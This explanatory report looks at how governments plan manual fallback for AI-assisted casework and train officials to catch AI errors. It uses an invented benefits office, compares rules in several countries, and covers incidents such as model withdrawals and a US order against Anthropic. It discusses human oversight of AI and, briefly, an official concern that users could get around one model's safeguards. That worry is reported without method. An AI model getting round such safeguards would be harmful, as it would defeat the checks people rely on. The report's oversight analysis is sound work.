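# Manual fallback exercises and training officials to question AI outputs in government

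## What manual fallback and questioning AI outputs mean in a government office

Manual fallback means staff doing a task with non-AI tools when the AI system that normally helps with it is unavailable or they cannot trust it. Questioning AI outputs means checking them against the evidence before acting on them. Governments need officials who can do both because AI now does some of the ordinary casework.

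An invented benefits office, used here as an example, pays a housing allowance to people on low incomes. Its forty officials decide about 300 applications a day. When an application arrives, a language model (software trained on very large amounts of text to produce text) summarises the file in one page. The file may run to sixty pages of payslips, tenancy papers and medical letters. A separate system gives the application a risk score from 0 to 100, which determines its place in the queue. Applications with the highest scores are sent for a closer check. An official reads the summary and the score, then decides the application. The language model drafts the decision letter and the official signs it.

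### An outage and a silent failure

One Monday the supplier's service goes down. The outage is obvious because the space for the summary is empty and the queue has no order. Applications keep arriving, so the office needs manual fallback. Officials read whole files themselves, a supervisor sorts the queue by a rule that a person can apply (oldest first, with pending evictions at the front), and letters come from templates. How quickly the fallback must start depends on the task. A letter confirming a new address can wait two weeks, but a payment that will prevent an eviction on Thursday cannot. The maximum tolerable outage is the longest a service can stop before the harm becomes unacceptable, and it differs for almost every task in this office.

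Benefits offices sometimes lose their systems. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) announced disruption to some online services on 27 November 2026 and later confirmed a cyber attack, though regular payments continued, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*.

A fallback exercise is any rehearsal of manual fallback, from a discussion to a day of real work. In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through a scenario without doing the work. In an AI-off exercise, they do real or realistic work with the AI switched off. The officials of the benefits office will readily agree in a tabletop exercise that they would just read the files, but half of them might discover in an AI-off exercise that they cannot work out an average wage from six irregular payslips.

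Now suppose the system stays up, but the supplier updates the language model and the summaries begin to leave out everything after page forty of a file. This is a silent failure, a fault in which the AI keeps running but its outputs are wrong. The screen looks the same as before. Medical letters tend to be at the back of the file, so people entitled to a disability supplement stop getting it. An outage plan doesn't help them because the system is still running. They depend on an official who wonders why the summary for a man in a wheelchair-adapted flat doesn't mention his health.

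The other outputs won't help her much. The draft letter is based on the summary, so it has the same gap, and comparing the two won't reveal it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem on a much larger scale, where a fault in one model can spread to all the applications that run on it.

Once she has noticed the problem, the office needs its manual fallback, because staff can no longer trust the summaries. Each kind of preparation therefore depends on the other. Officials have little basis for judging the income figures in a summary if they have never pulled such figures out of a file unaided. However well the office has rehearsed the fallback, they won't start it unless they doubt the summary.

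Officials' ability to check AI outputs doesn't depend entirely on being able to do the work themselves. Anyone can spot a letter with the wrong name on it, and an expert in a hurry will miss many errors. Bengio and colleagues report an argument that weaker decision-making skills could impair people's oversight of AI in critical sectors, but they call such society-wide effects highly speculative. The narrower claim about a single office is more plausible, because people judge a summary partly by knowing what should be in it.

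### Too much trust, too little trust and lost skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice too readily, and it produces two kinds of error. An official may follow wrong advice. For example, a summary lists the wages of an applicant's sister as the applicant's own, and the official refuses the claim even though the payslip in the file has the sister's name on it. An official may also miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, an application has a low risk score, but its file holds two tenancy agreements with different rents. The official would once have asked about the difference, but now approves the application because no warning appeared. Bengio and colleagues cite studies of both errors from aviation and task monitoring, where the automation was not AI, and report that the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable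 people are for the result.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, the tendency to reject automated advice that is correct. Suppose an appeal panel overturns the refusal in the sister's-wages case, embarrassing the official. The next week the system correctly flags that another applicant has entered the same rent twice, and she dismisses the warning. A course that taught the whole office to distrust the AI could easily lead officials to reject more correct advice, replacing one kind of wrong decision with another.

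The two tendencies are hard to tell apart from the outside. Many offices would look first at the override rate, the share of AI recommendations that officials change or reject. Suppose the system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. An official who rejects exactly those 50 has an override rate of 5%, but so does an official who rejects 50 good recommendations and accepts all the bad ones. To distinguish between them, somebody has to know the right answer in advance. A tester can therefore use a planted error, a known mistake put into AI output to see whether the reviewer finds it. A decide-first procedure, by contrast, requires the official to record a judgement before seeing the AI's advice, so that she has her own view to compare with it.

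Skill decay is loss of the ability to do a task through lack of practice. A caseworker in the benefits office used to calculate earnings from raw payslips in ten minutes. After two years of reading AI summaries, she needs forty and has forgotten the rule for tips. A recruit who joined after the AI arrived never learned the skill, which leaves the office with the same gap. Evidence of skill decay from AI use so far comes mainly from medicine. The *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), written for audit committees by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, lists loss of institutional knowledge and overreliance on automated systems among the risks that workforce plans should address. It also asks committees to check whether anyone is managing the risks to entry-level learning.

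### What governments use AI for now

The invented office is not far-fetched. The National Audit Office lists the kinds of AI that it has seen public bodies use or consider:

- fraud and error detection, such as flagging suspect claims or invoices
- imaging, including facial recognition at passport gates
- document processing, which copies details from application forms into case systems
- operations, including sorting correspondence and assessing which health, tax or social security cases need further checks
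- research and monitoring, such as spotting patterns of tax fraud
- text generation, mostly summaries of documents and meetings
- virtual assistants that draft emails and documents
- coding assistants

Each of the office's three tools resembles one that the UK government is using or testing. DWP is testing a model that helps to pick Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. It already uses another to find child maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*. Probation officers in England and Wales have had a tool that transcribes their meetings since early 2026, and it is officially estimated to save 450,000 hours a year, according to the National Audit Office's *AI transcription tool used by probation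 officers*. The Home Office uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews. Microsoft's Copilot is the main approved tool for everyday drafting in UK central government.

US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, of which 1,818 had reached a pilot or full deployment, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The Forum reports that the total rose 105% in a year, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports a 69% rise, apparently because it starts from a higher count for 2024. Brookings also found that 17 of the Social Security Administration's uses, or 52%, support service delivery and benefits processing.

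The National Audit Office points out that suppliers now build AI into ordinary software as a background function, and that users do not always notice. Staff cannot rehearse working without AI if they do not know their software uses it.

### Checking a score and checking a text

An official can check a risk score against the application file, which predates the score. If an application scores 90, she can open the file and see whether it contains anything that would justify concern, such as a gap in the payslips or an address that does not match.

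In practice the comparison is rougher than that, partly because she may not know what drove the score. IBTimes UK reported that DWP keeps some of its model's criteria confidential to protect the benefit system. Brookings notes that administrators can trace an odd database result step by step, but may find it hard to explain or even reproduce an AI suggestion to deny or investigate somebody. She will also often find nothing wrong. Research by the Administrative Fairness Lab, cited by IBTimes UK, found that only 21% of Universal Credit reviews identify a payment error. That figure covers reviews in general, not just claims the new model selects, but an official who assumes that every selected claim contains an error will be mistaken most of the time. The comparison also happens only if someone opens the file, which is least likely when the score is low.

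Generated text has to be checked differently. A one-page summary may contain thirty separate claims about a person's life, any of which can be wrong even if the rest are right, so the official has to trace each one that matters to its source. In a March 2026 legal opinion commissioned by the campaign group Open Rights Group and reported by the immigration-law service EIN, lawyers stressed that the Home Office's asylum tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" and do not merely index existing sources. Johari (2026) adds that the official gets no indication of where that text departs from the interview.

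The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that officials with AI summaries got through interview transcripts 23 minutes faster on average in 2024 pilots, a saving of 32%. But the designers had left references to the transcript out of the summaries to keep the pilot simple, and some officials said the summaries saved them little time as a result. A companion tool for searching country policy did cite its sources, and users said it gave them enough information and references for 82% of their queries.

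The Home Office also found no effect on the quality of decisions. However, technical specialists had checked every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete before officials in the pilot read them. The pilot therefore could not show whether officials would have caught those errors themselves.

That filter has mostly gone since the national rollout in April 2026. According to the Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports from official disclosures that 139 of 203 checked summaries passed and 45 failed (the remaining 19 are unexplained). Because the marking rules have changed since the pilot, the rise in the failure rate from 9% to 22% does not show that the tool has got worse. Under the newer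 rules, a summary fails if it is not useful for orientation or scores badly on factual consistency. Leaving out the most important facts is marked separately, under relevance, and a poor relevance score cannot make a summary fail.

That gap matters because omissions are the hardest errors to see. Illingworth observes that a reader cannot spot one without already knowing what should be there. An official checking a summary therefore has two tasks. She has to confirm that the source supports each claim, which good references make quick, and she has to read the file to find what the summary left out. No amount of checking the summary's claims would reveal the lost medical letters in the benefits office.

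### Authority to overrule and ability to overrule

Governments tend to answer worries about AI by pointing out that a person decides. DWP has promised that a member of staff will always make the decision on a reviewed claim. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026), the minister then responsible, said that the asylum tool is only an aid and that officials must read all the evidence before deciding.

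Statements like these give the official the authority to disagree with the AI and make her decision the one that counts. Legal duties aside, they do not establish that she is able to disagree. To do so, she needs time to open the file, information that lets her trace a claim or make sense of a score, and enough skill to recognize a wrong answer. If the official in the benefits office has twelve minutes per application and a sixty-page file, she keeps her full authority to overrule the summary but will almost never have grounds to.

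The time saving is the most awkward part of the asylum case. Illingworth argues that the 23 minutes saved are minutes officials would have spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that its summary replaces the record they must read. This may be slightly too strong, because the tool is also meant to refresh an official's memory of a case, and a second reading can properly be faster than a first. But no published measurement separates the time saved by faster rereading from the time saved by not reading.

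Time pressure can harm decisions with or without AI. The UK's borders inspector found that a strong focus on productivity had contributed to a decline in the quality of asylum decisions, according to EIN. An internal team sampled 47 decisions to grant asylum in August and September 2025, all made by officials with the authority they needed, and judged that 37 had insufficient evidence.

Overruling one output is also different from stopping the system. Any official in the benefits office can reject a summary, but only the head of operations can order all forty officials to stop using them, which is what a silent failure requires. An official who finds three missing medical letters in a morning therefore needs a way to reach the manager who can act on it. At the Home Office, officials report bad summaries to an email inbox. By Illingworth's account, it received seven reports in four months,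 although the tool's summaries failed about a fifth of the specialists' checks.

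## What the rules require agencies to plan and teach

Government rules on AI often require agencies to train their staff. They less often require a plan for working without the AI, and almost never require proof that either works. Canada's main rule has covered both training and fallback plans in one document.

### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has bound federal departments since 2019. Its definition of an automated decision system covers any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that partial automation counts. If the invented benefits office were a Canadian federal one, the directive would still cover its risk score even if an official signed every letter.

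How much a department must do depends on the system's impact level. Departments work this out with a compulsory questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk points, as a percentage of the maximum, put the system into one of four levels:

- Level I (0% to 25%): little or no impact, usually brief and reversible
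- Level II (26% to 50%): moderate impact, usually short-term and probably reversible
- Level III (51% to 75%): high impact, often ongoing and hard to reverse
- Level IV (76% to 100%): very high impact, often permanent

A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points gets 15% off its risk score, which can lower the system's level. Suppose the benefits office scores 90 risk points, or 53%, which is Level III. If it also earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, its risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system drops to Level II. The mitigation questions deal with consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. An office could therefore get a lower level and a lighter training duty largely through work that has little to do with whether its officials can catch an error.

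Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in effect until June 2025, training requirements rose with a system's impact level. Level I had none. Level II required documentation on the system's design and functionality. Level III also required staff to complete training courses. At Level IV, the courses had to recur, and the department needed a way to verify that staff had completed them.

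Moving from Level II to Level III would be the biggest step for the benefits office, because a department could meet the Level II duty by giving its caseworkers a manual. The verification at Level IV only confirms that officials attended the training, so an official could complete the course every year and still not notice that the medical letters are missing from her summaries.

The 2023 text also had a continuity clause. It required nothing at the lowest level, but at higher levels departments had to establish recovery strategies and business continuity plans in case the system was unavailable. It did not require them to exercise those plans. The clause also suited outages better than silent failures, because a system that produces faulty summaries is still available.

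### What Canada changed in 2025

Canadian officials had been reconsidering the continuity clause for some time. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, listed contingency planning among the directive's challenges and risks. The next review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed deleting the clause because the government's general security policy already covered continuity.

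The draft wording in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would also have rewritten the training requirement. Everyone who develops, uses, manages or makes decisions relating to a system would have received training suited to their role, at all four levels. This would have been a clear improvement for officials working with Level I or Level II systems. At Levels III and IV, the training would also have had to recur and cover technical aspects of the system. But the draft no longer required departments to verify that training had been completed at Level IV.

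Another proposed clause would have required departments to document complaints, unexpected impacts and each time a human overrode the system, then use the findings to correct problems. These records would be more useful than an override rate alone, because a complaint can show that an accepted recommendation was wrong. They would still miss many errors, because an applicant who never learns that the summary left out her medical letter has no reason to complain, and an applicant who is overpaid by mistake may prefer not to.

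Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The summary in the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* mentions stronger testing and monitoring, more accountability for senior officials and greater consistency with other policies. It does not mention training or continuity.

The continuity clause may well have survived in the amended directive, judging by the rule numbers in a questionnaire that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat updated in May 2026. The questionnaire cites the rule on gender-based analysis as subsection 6.3.8 and the rule on legal advice as 6.3.12, which leaves room for three rules in between. The 2023 text had three rules there, on training, continuity and security, but the 2024 draft dropped the continuity rule and had only two. The Secretariat could also have replaced the continuity clause with something new.

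If it did not survive, departments have to rely on the general rules in the Directive on Security Management. The Financial Consumer Agency of Canada's *Business Continuity Plan (BCP)* is an example of a plan under those rules, and it aims to restore time-critical activities to a minimum level of service. Planning around activities is sensible because the public needs to be paid, whatever software is used. The danger is that a department lists "assess applications" as a critical activity without noting that its officials now do this from AI summaries.

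A plan can also concentrate on repairing the technology. ESDC (2022), the federal department responsible for employment insurance and old-age pensions, audited its IT continuity planning and described disaster recovery as restoring IT systems, supported by technical recovery plans. Such plans are necessary, but they don't help officials decide applications while the systems are down. A department could restore its servers on time without learning whether anyone can still calculate earnings from payslips.

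### The EU AI Act and the 2026 Omnibus

Article 4 of the EU AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, covers training. In its original wording, which began to apply in February 2025, organisations that provide or use AI must do their best to ensure that their staff have "a sufficient level of AI literacy". They must take account of what their staff already know and where those staff will use the system. The duty is broader than Canada's old training ladder, because it covers a low-risk drafting assistant as well as a system that scores benefit claims, but it is also vaguer. According to the European Commission's questions and answers, Article 4 does not oblige an organisation to measure what its employees know.

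Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, and some that help them examine asylum applications.

Article 14 governs the design of the system, so it mainly binds the provider. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias, which overseers must be able to "remain aware" of. This is a modest demand, because an official can know that people trust summaries too readily and still have no reason to doubt a particular summary.

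Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is a better rule than a promise that a person will decide, because it requires both the authority to overrule the system and the ability to do so. But the article sets no test of competence, so an agency could offer a job title and a course certificate as proof.

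Deployers must also suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Staff then have to work without the system, as they would in an outage. Article 27 comes closest to requiring a plan for this. It requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it, and to describe what they will do if the risks materialise. An agency could include manual fallback in that description, but the article does not require it to do so or to rehearse the fallback.

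The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU completed in 2026, has delayed the rules on high-risk AI systems. Most of these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to benefits and asylum systems, and the later one to AI built into regulated products. In *The AI Digital Omnibus*, the law firm Matheson advises organisations to continue preparing despite the delay.

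Article 4 was part of the same negotiation. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to replace the duty on organisations with a duty on member states and the Commission itself to encourage AI literacy. Under that proposal, an official who wants her agency to pay for a course could no longer cite Article 4 as a duty on the agency. Agencies should check the amended article before relying on the 2024 wording.

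Guidance for the EU's own institutions links oversight to training more directly. A checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor, EDPS (2026), recommends formal, robust and fail-safe oversight, supported by training and technical safeguards, where automated decisions pose a high risk to people. It also notes that how well human oversight works depends on how an organisation designs and implements it. The checklist is not law, though, and "fail-safe" oversight may not require staff who can do the work by hand.

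### The United States, the United Kingdom and Australia

In the United States, the main rule is M-25-21, a memorandum the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Its strictest requirements apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A score that determines who gets a benefit would surely qualify, but an agency might claim that a summary is only background reading and so not high-impact.

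Agencies must give the people who operate high-impact AI enough training, assessment and oversight to interpret its output and manage the risks. The training should recur and cover the particular system and its use. This is more helpful than general AI literacy because a caseworker needs to know, for example, that a particular summariser leaves out the end of long files, not just that language models make mistakes. The memorandum does not require agencies to test whether operators find errors, although the word "assessment" could support such a test.

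M-25-21 requires agencies to have a suitable fail-safe where practicable, to reduce the risk of significant harm. An automatic shutdown might satisfy this requirement. Agencies must also stop using high-impact AI that does not meet the memorandum's minimum practices. As in the EU, an agency may have to switch a system off but has no equally specific duty to show that its staff can do the work without it.

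The UK relies more on guidance. The government's *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, sets out ten principles for civil servants, including keeping meaningful human control at the right stages and having the skills to use AI. The National Audit Office's guide covers lost skills and overreliance more fully, but it only helps audit committees ask questions and cannot require departments to run exercises.

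UK data protection law gives agencies a stronger reason to care whether human review works. Under the UK GDPR, people have extra rights, including the right to human intervention, when a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect is "solely automated". Whether a decision falls into that category depends partly on whether a person reviews it. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's public-sector innovation office, LOTI, and the law firm Shoosmiths, advises that review must be timely, meaningful and competent, and "more than a token gesture".

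Suppose a lawyer for a refused applicant finds that the benefits office's officials accepted all of the machine's last thousand recommendations, including the wrong ones. She could argue that the human review was a formality and that the machine made the decision. Evidence that officials regularly catch planted errors would help the office answer her. The law therefore gives the office a reason to collect such evidence, although it does not prescribe the test. That reason may be weaker now, because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxes the restrictions on solely automated decisions.

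Version 2.0 of Australia's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, which took effect in December 2025, requires agencies to train all their staff in responsible AI use. This covers more people than the American rule on operators, but a general course teaches a caseworker less about the specific system she uses.

### Exercises and error detection

Some general continuity rules require exercises. The US government's catalogue of security controls, NIST Special Publication 800-53, includes testing contingency plans for federal information systems. In Britain, regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 require councils and other emergency responders to provide for exercising their continuity plans.

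These rules are useful, but an agency can follow them without switching off its AI. The NIST catalogue accepts checklists and tabletop exercises as tests, so a benefits office could record a successful test without anyone processing a case by hand. The British regulations cover emergencies, and a supplier's faulty update to a language model would rarely count as one.

None of the AI instruments compared here requires an agency to hold an exercise with the AI switched off or to measure how many of the AI's errors its officials detect. Canada's proposed record of overrides and the American duty to assess operators come closest, but an agency could satisfy both without ever testing whether its officials notice a planted error.

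Canada's directive already sets stricter requirements for systems that could do more harm. A government could use the same method to require an AI-off exercise and a planted-error test only for systems at Levels III and IV. This limit would address a fair argument for keeping government-wide rules general, which is that an annual exercise for every meeting transcriber would waste time. Staff could probably lose many of their AI tools for a week without harming anyone.

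| Instrument | Training duty | Continuity duty | Test required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: directive, 2023 text | None at Level I, documentation at II, courses at III, recurring courses at IV | Recovery strategies and continuity plans at higher levels | Proof of course completion at Level IV; no exercise |
| Canada: draft changes, 2024 | Role-based training at every level, recurring at III and IV | Clause deleted; general security rules apply | Record of overrides; no exercise or error-detection measure |
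| EU AI Act, 2024 wording | AI literacy for staff; competent, trained overseers for high-risk systems | Suspend risky systems; public bodies describe their response to risks | No exercise or error-detection measure |
| US: M-25-21 | Recurring, system-specific training for operators of high-impact AI | Fail-safe where practicable | Assessment of operators, with no set method; no AI-off exercise |
| UK: *AI Playbook* and National Audit Office guide | Guidance on skills and overreliance | No binding duty in either document | None |
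| Australia: AI policy, version 2.0 | Compulsory training for all staff | No specific duty to prepare manual fallback | No AI-off exercise or error-detection measure |

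## Deciding which work must continue without AI

A fallback plan settles in advance which tasks staff will carry on with, how they will do them and who gives the word. The rules leave most of this to the agency. The steps go in this order because each one uses the answers from the one before:

1. List every task that uses AI, including AI inside bought software and AI that staff use unofficially.
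2. Set a maximum tolerable outage for each task.
3. Record what disappears with the AI and what remains.
4. Choose a fallback.
5. Name the people who may start it, and the trigger on which they act.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives similar advice to customers that run AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Its *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* starts with an inventory of critical processes, ranked by the harm that would result if the agents stopped.

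### Finding the AI

The National Audit Office notes that Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace now include AI assistants by default. A list of approved AI tools will miss these assistants.

In February 2026, President Trump ordered US agencies to stop using Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, and they had to quickly find where they were using it. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reviewed the 2025 AI inventories of 20 agencies. About half mentioned Claude or Anthropic, which FedScoop thought was almost certainly an undercount. The Treasury's inventory did not mention Claude, although roughly 100 Treasury engineers were writing code with Anthropic's products. The Department of Veterans Affairs did better, noting in its inventory that a cybersecurity tool from the vendor Andesite AI ran on Claude through Amazon's cloud. Without that note, readers of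 the inventory would not have known that an order against Anthropic could affect the tool.

Each entry therefore needs to name the task, the product, the model inside it and the cloud service that hosts the model. Suppliers know the last two, and a contract can require them to disclose both and to give notice of changes.

Unofficial AI use is harder to find because staff may have reasons to hide it. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes a US official who pays for Claude privately and gets as much done in 20 minutes at home as in four hours on government systems. The official didn't say whether the work done at home was government work. But an office where several people did government work this way would depend on a tool that no inventory lists. Managers will probably learn more by asking which tasks would take longer without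 AI than by asking who has broken the rules.

### How long each task can wait

Each task needs its own maximum tolerable outage, rather than one limit for the whole AI system, because the same summariser can be used for both evictions and changes of address, which can tolerate different delays.

The *Information System Contingency Plan (ISCP) Exercise Handbook* from CMS, the agency that runs the US Medicare and Medicaid health programmes, also sets the limit on disruption for the function that a system supports. The limit includes "work recovery time", the time staff need to clear the backlog after the system returns. An office that can tolerate ten days of disruption therefore needs the system back in less than ten days.

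The people who set these limits should be those who know what happens to applicants, usually casework managers. For the benefits office, their answers might look like this:

| Task | What disappears | What remains | Maximum tolerable outage | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments that prevent an eviction | Summary, place in the queue | Full file, eviction notice | One day | Manual work, before anything else |
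| Ordinary new applications | Summary, risk score, draft letter | Full file, letter templates | Ten working days | Manual work at a slower rate |
| Looking up benefit rules | AI search | Rulebook and its index | Half a day | Ordinary keyword search |
| Letters confirming a new address | Draft letter | Letter templates | Two weeks | Postponement |

Officials can usually manage without AI drafts because they can write from a template. Losing an AI ranking of cases is worse, because officials looking at an unsorted queue cannot tell which file contains an urgent document, such as an eviction notice, and should be opened first.

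The office should also check that everything in the "what remains" column still exists and is up to date. It may have deleted its templates when it adopted the drafting tool, or stopped updating the rulebook index because everyone used the AI search.

### Provider outages and wider IT failures

In a provider outage, the AI stops but the office's other technology still works, so officials can open files, make payments and telephone applicants. This is the easiest loss to plan for, and probably the one most people imagine when they hear "AI outage".

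A wider IT failure can also make the files unavailable, so that staff can't fall back on reading them on a screen. A cyber attack like the one on DWP in November 2026 might do this. The office needs offline copies of its instructions, its contact list and a recent list of urgent cases. AWS warns that organisations often store emergency instructions in a system that depends on the one that has failed, and calls this the most common and most dangerous mistake in emergency plans.

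### A model withdrawn in one evening

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to block all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government was concerned that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Its other models kept running.

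How much service customers lost depended on how they used the models. *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, an Estonian news report from am.ee, says that new chat sessions moved to the user's default model or to an older one, Opus 4.8, while open Fable 5 sessions ended in errors and requests that other software sent to Fable 5 failed. An official typing questions into a chat window could therefore have continued with a different model, but an overnight program that summarised files with Fable 5 would have stopped.

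Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so hardly any office could have built its casework around it. Even so, a ServeTheHome writer's software project stopped because the older models were much less accurate at it. Parts of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, also lost access to Mythos 5 that month (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July (Schenck, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*), but Mythos 5 returned only for US organisations that the government had approved (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*).

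Governments outside the United States should look closely at the order's wording, because nearly every official in a British or Canadian office is a foreign national under American law. Those offices would have lost the models even if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says such controls can also apply to a model that staff use only indirectly, through an internal tool.

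The automatic switch to an older model prevents an outage, but the office may not have tested that model on its files. If the older model handles long files badly, errors in its summaries will be harder to notice than an outage. The supplier should have to tell the office whenever it makes such a switch.

### The order to stop using Anthropic

On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered US agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. PBS News reported that most agencies had to stop immediately and that the Pentagon had six months, but FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* described the six months as applying to agencies already using the technology. Several agencies stopped within days anyway.

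The agencies' next steps depended on how they had been using Claude. The Treasury's engineers moved to coding tools from OpenAI and Google, and a spokesman told FedScoop the change had been easy. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, had been testing Claude for summaries and drafts. It simply stopped, and expected no effect on its work.

The State Department had built its internal chatbot, StateChat, to run on several models, so it could remove Claude and keep the chatbot. According to a memo to staff quoted in Geo News' *US State Department switches to OpenAI*, StateChat would use OpenAI's GPT-4.1 "for now". The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* called that model outdated. Thousands of staff could still use StateChat for summarising and translating, though possibly with worse results.

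The Department of Health and Human Services had given Claude to all its staff in December. It switched Claude off at once and, as The Jerusalem Post reported, urged staff to use other tools. A few days later, when staff had already lost Claude, the department's AI office told the chief information officers of its divisions to begin contingency planning by "understanding dependencies and identifying potential alternatives".

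The Pentagon had the hardest time replacing Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported in March that the department would need more than a month just to start the transition. Air Force Times reported that some staff went back to querying large datasets by hand in Excel. In September, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told Vincent and other reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and that Maven, its main intelligence platform, had moved months earlier.

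People who had worked with the Pentagon gave the BBC a different account, which Prensa Libre republished in *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*. They said the military kept using Claude for intelligence analysis and operations against Iran until about a week before the department confirmed it had stopped. By either account, the removal missed its end-of-August deadline.

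The courts have since split. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reported that a California judge ruled against the government-wide measures on 27 August. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

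For a fallback plan, the timing of the dispute matters more than which side was right. The California ruling came six months after agencies had begun switching off Claude, and an office with a one-day limit on eviction payments cannot wait that long for a ruling. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that federal contractors relying on Anthropic's models face legal risk and disruption, so an agency could also lose AI-supported work that it contracts out.

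### Choosing among the fallbacks

A second AI supplier keeps the office closest to its normal speed. It works best when the office can change the model without rebuilding the application. In FedScoop's *Secret Service ditches Anthropic's Claude*, the Secret Service's chief information officer, Chris Kraft, said the models in its coding application were "easy to change out" and stressed testing the alternatives before they are needed.

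Testing the second model matters more for casework than for code. A programmer can run the code and often see at once that it fails, but a summary that leaves out a medical letter still reads well. The benefits office should test the second model on old files whose important facts it already knows, and keep the results with the plan.

Simpler software, such as fixed sorting rules, letter templates and keyword search, is cheap and behaves the same way every time. It needs working computers, and although it can put the oldest applications first, it cannot detect that a handwritten letter mentions a wheelchair.

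Manual work is slow, but it can replace the AI in more tasks than any other fallback can, provided the office still has people who know how to do them. AWS warns against procedures that only one or two people can carry out. In an office that has used AI for years, those people may be the ones closest to retirement.

Postponing work has no drawback on the first day and suits letters that can wait a fortnight, but it is a poor default for anything else. Offices that have not chosen a fallback end up postponing everything, including urgent work such as evictions.

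### When the second supplier fails too

Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model. Having two contracts does not necessarily fix that, because both suppliers may depend on the same thing. Two products can run on one model, as when an office buys Claude directly and also buys a tool like Andesite's. Two different models can run on one company's cloud. The office will also lose access to both if its own network or login system goes down.

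One government can also restrict several suppliers. Two weeks after the order on Anthropic's models, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the Trump administration's request, the Associated Press reported. Nobody lost a model they were already using, but a foreign government with two American suppliers is less protected than it may think.

A second model may miss a silent failure that starts in the material both models read. If the office's scanner drops every page after the fortieth, and the medical letters are among those pages, both models will leave them out, and their agreement will make the summary look more reliable. Officials can find the gap only by checking the paper file or asking the applicant.

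The four-part list of AI uses helps the office identify uses that could fail together because they rely on the same model or cloud service. For tasks with a maximum tolerable outage of a day or less, the office should have a manual fallback in case the second supplier also fails.

### What three days without AI costs

Suppose a second, much busier office pays grants towards heating bills. It receives 1,200 applications a day. Each of its 40 officers decides 30 a day with AI, so the office exactly keeps up. Without AI, each officer decides 12 a day. The office then decides only 480, and the backlog grows by 720 a day, reaching 2,160 after three days.

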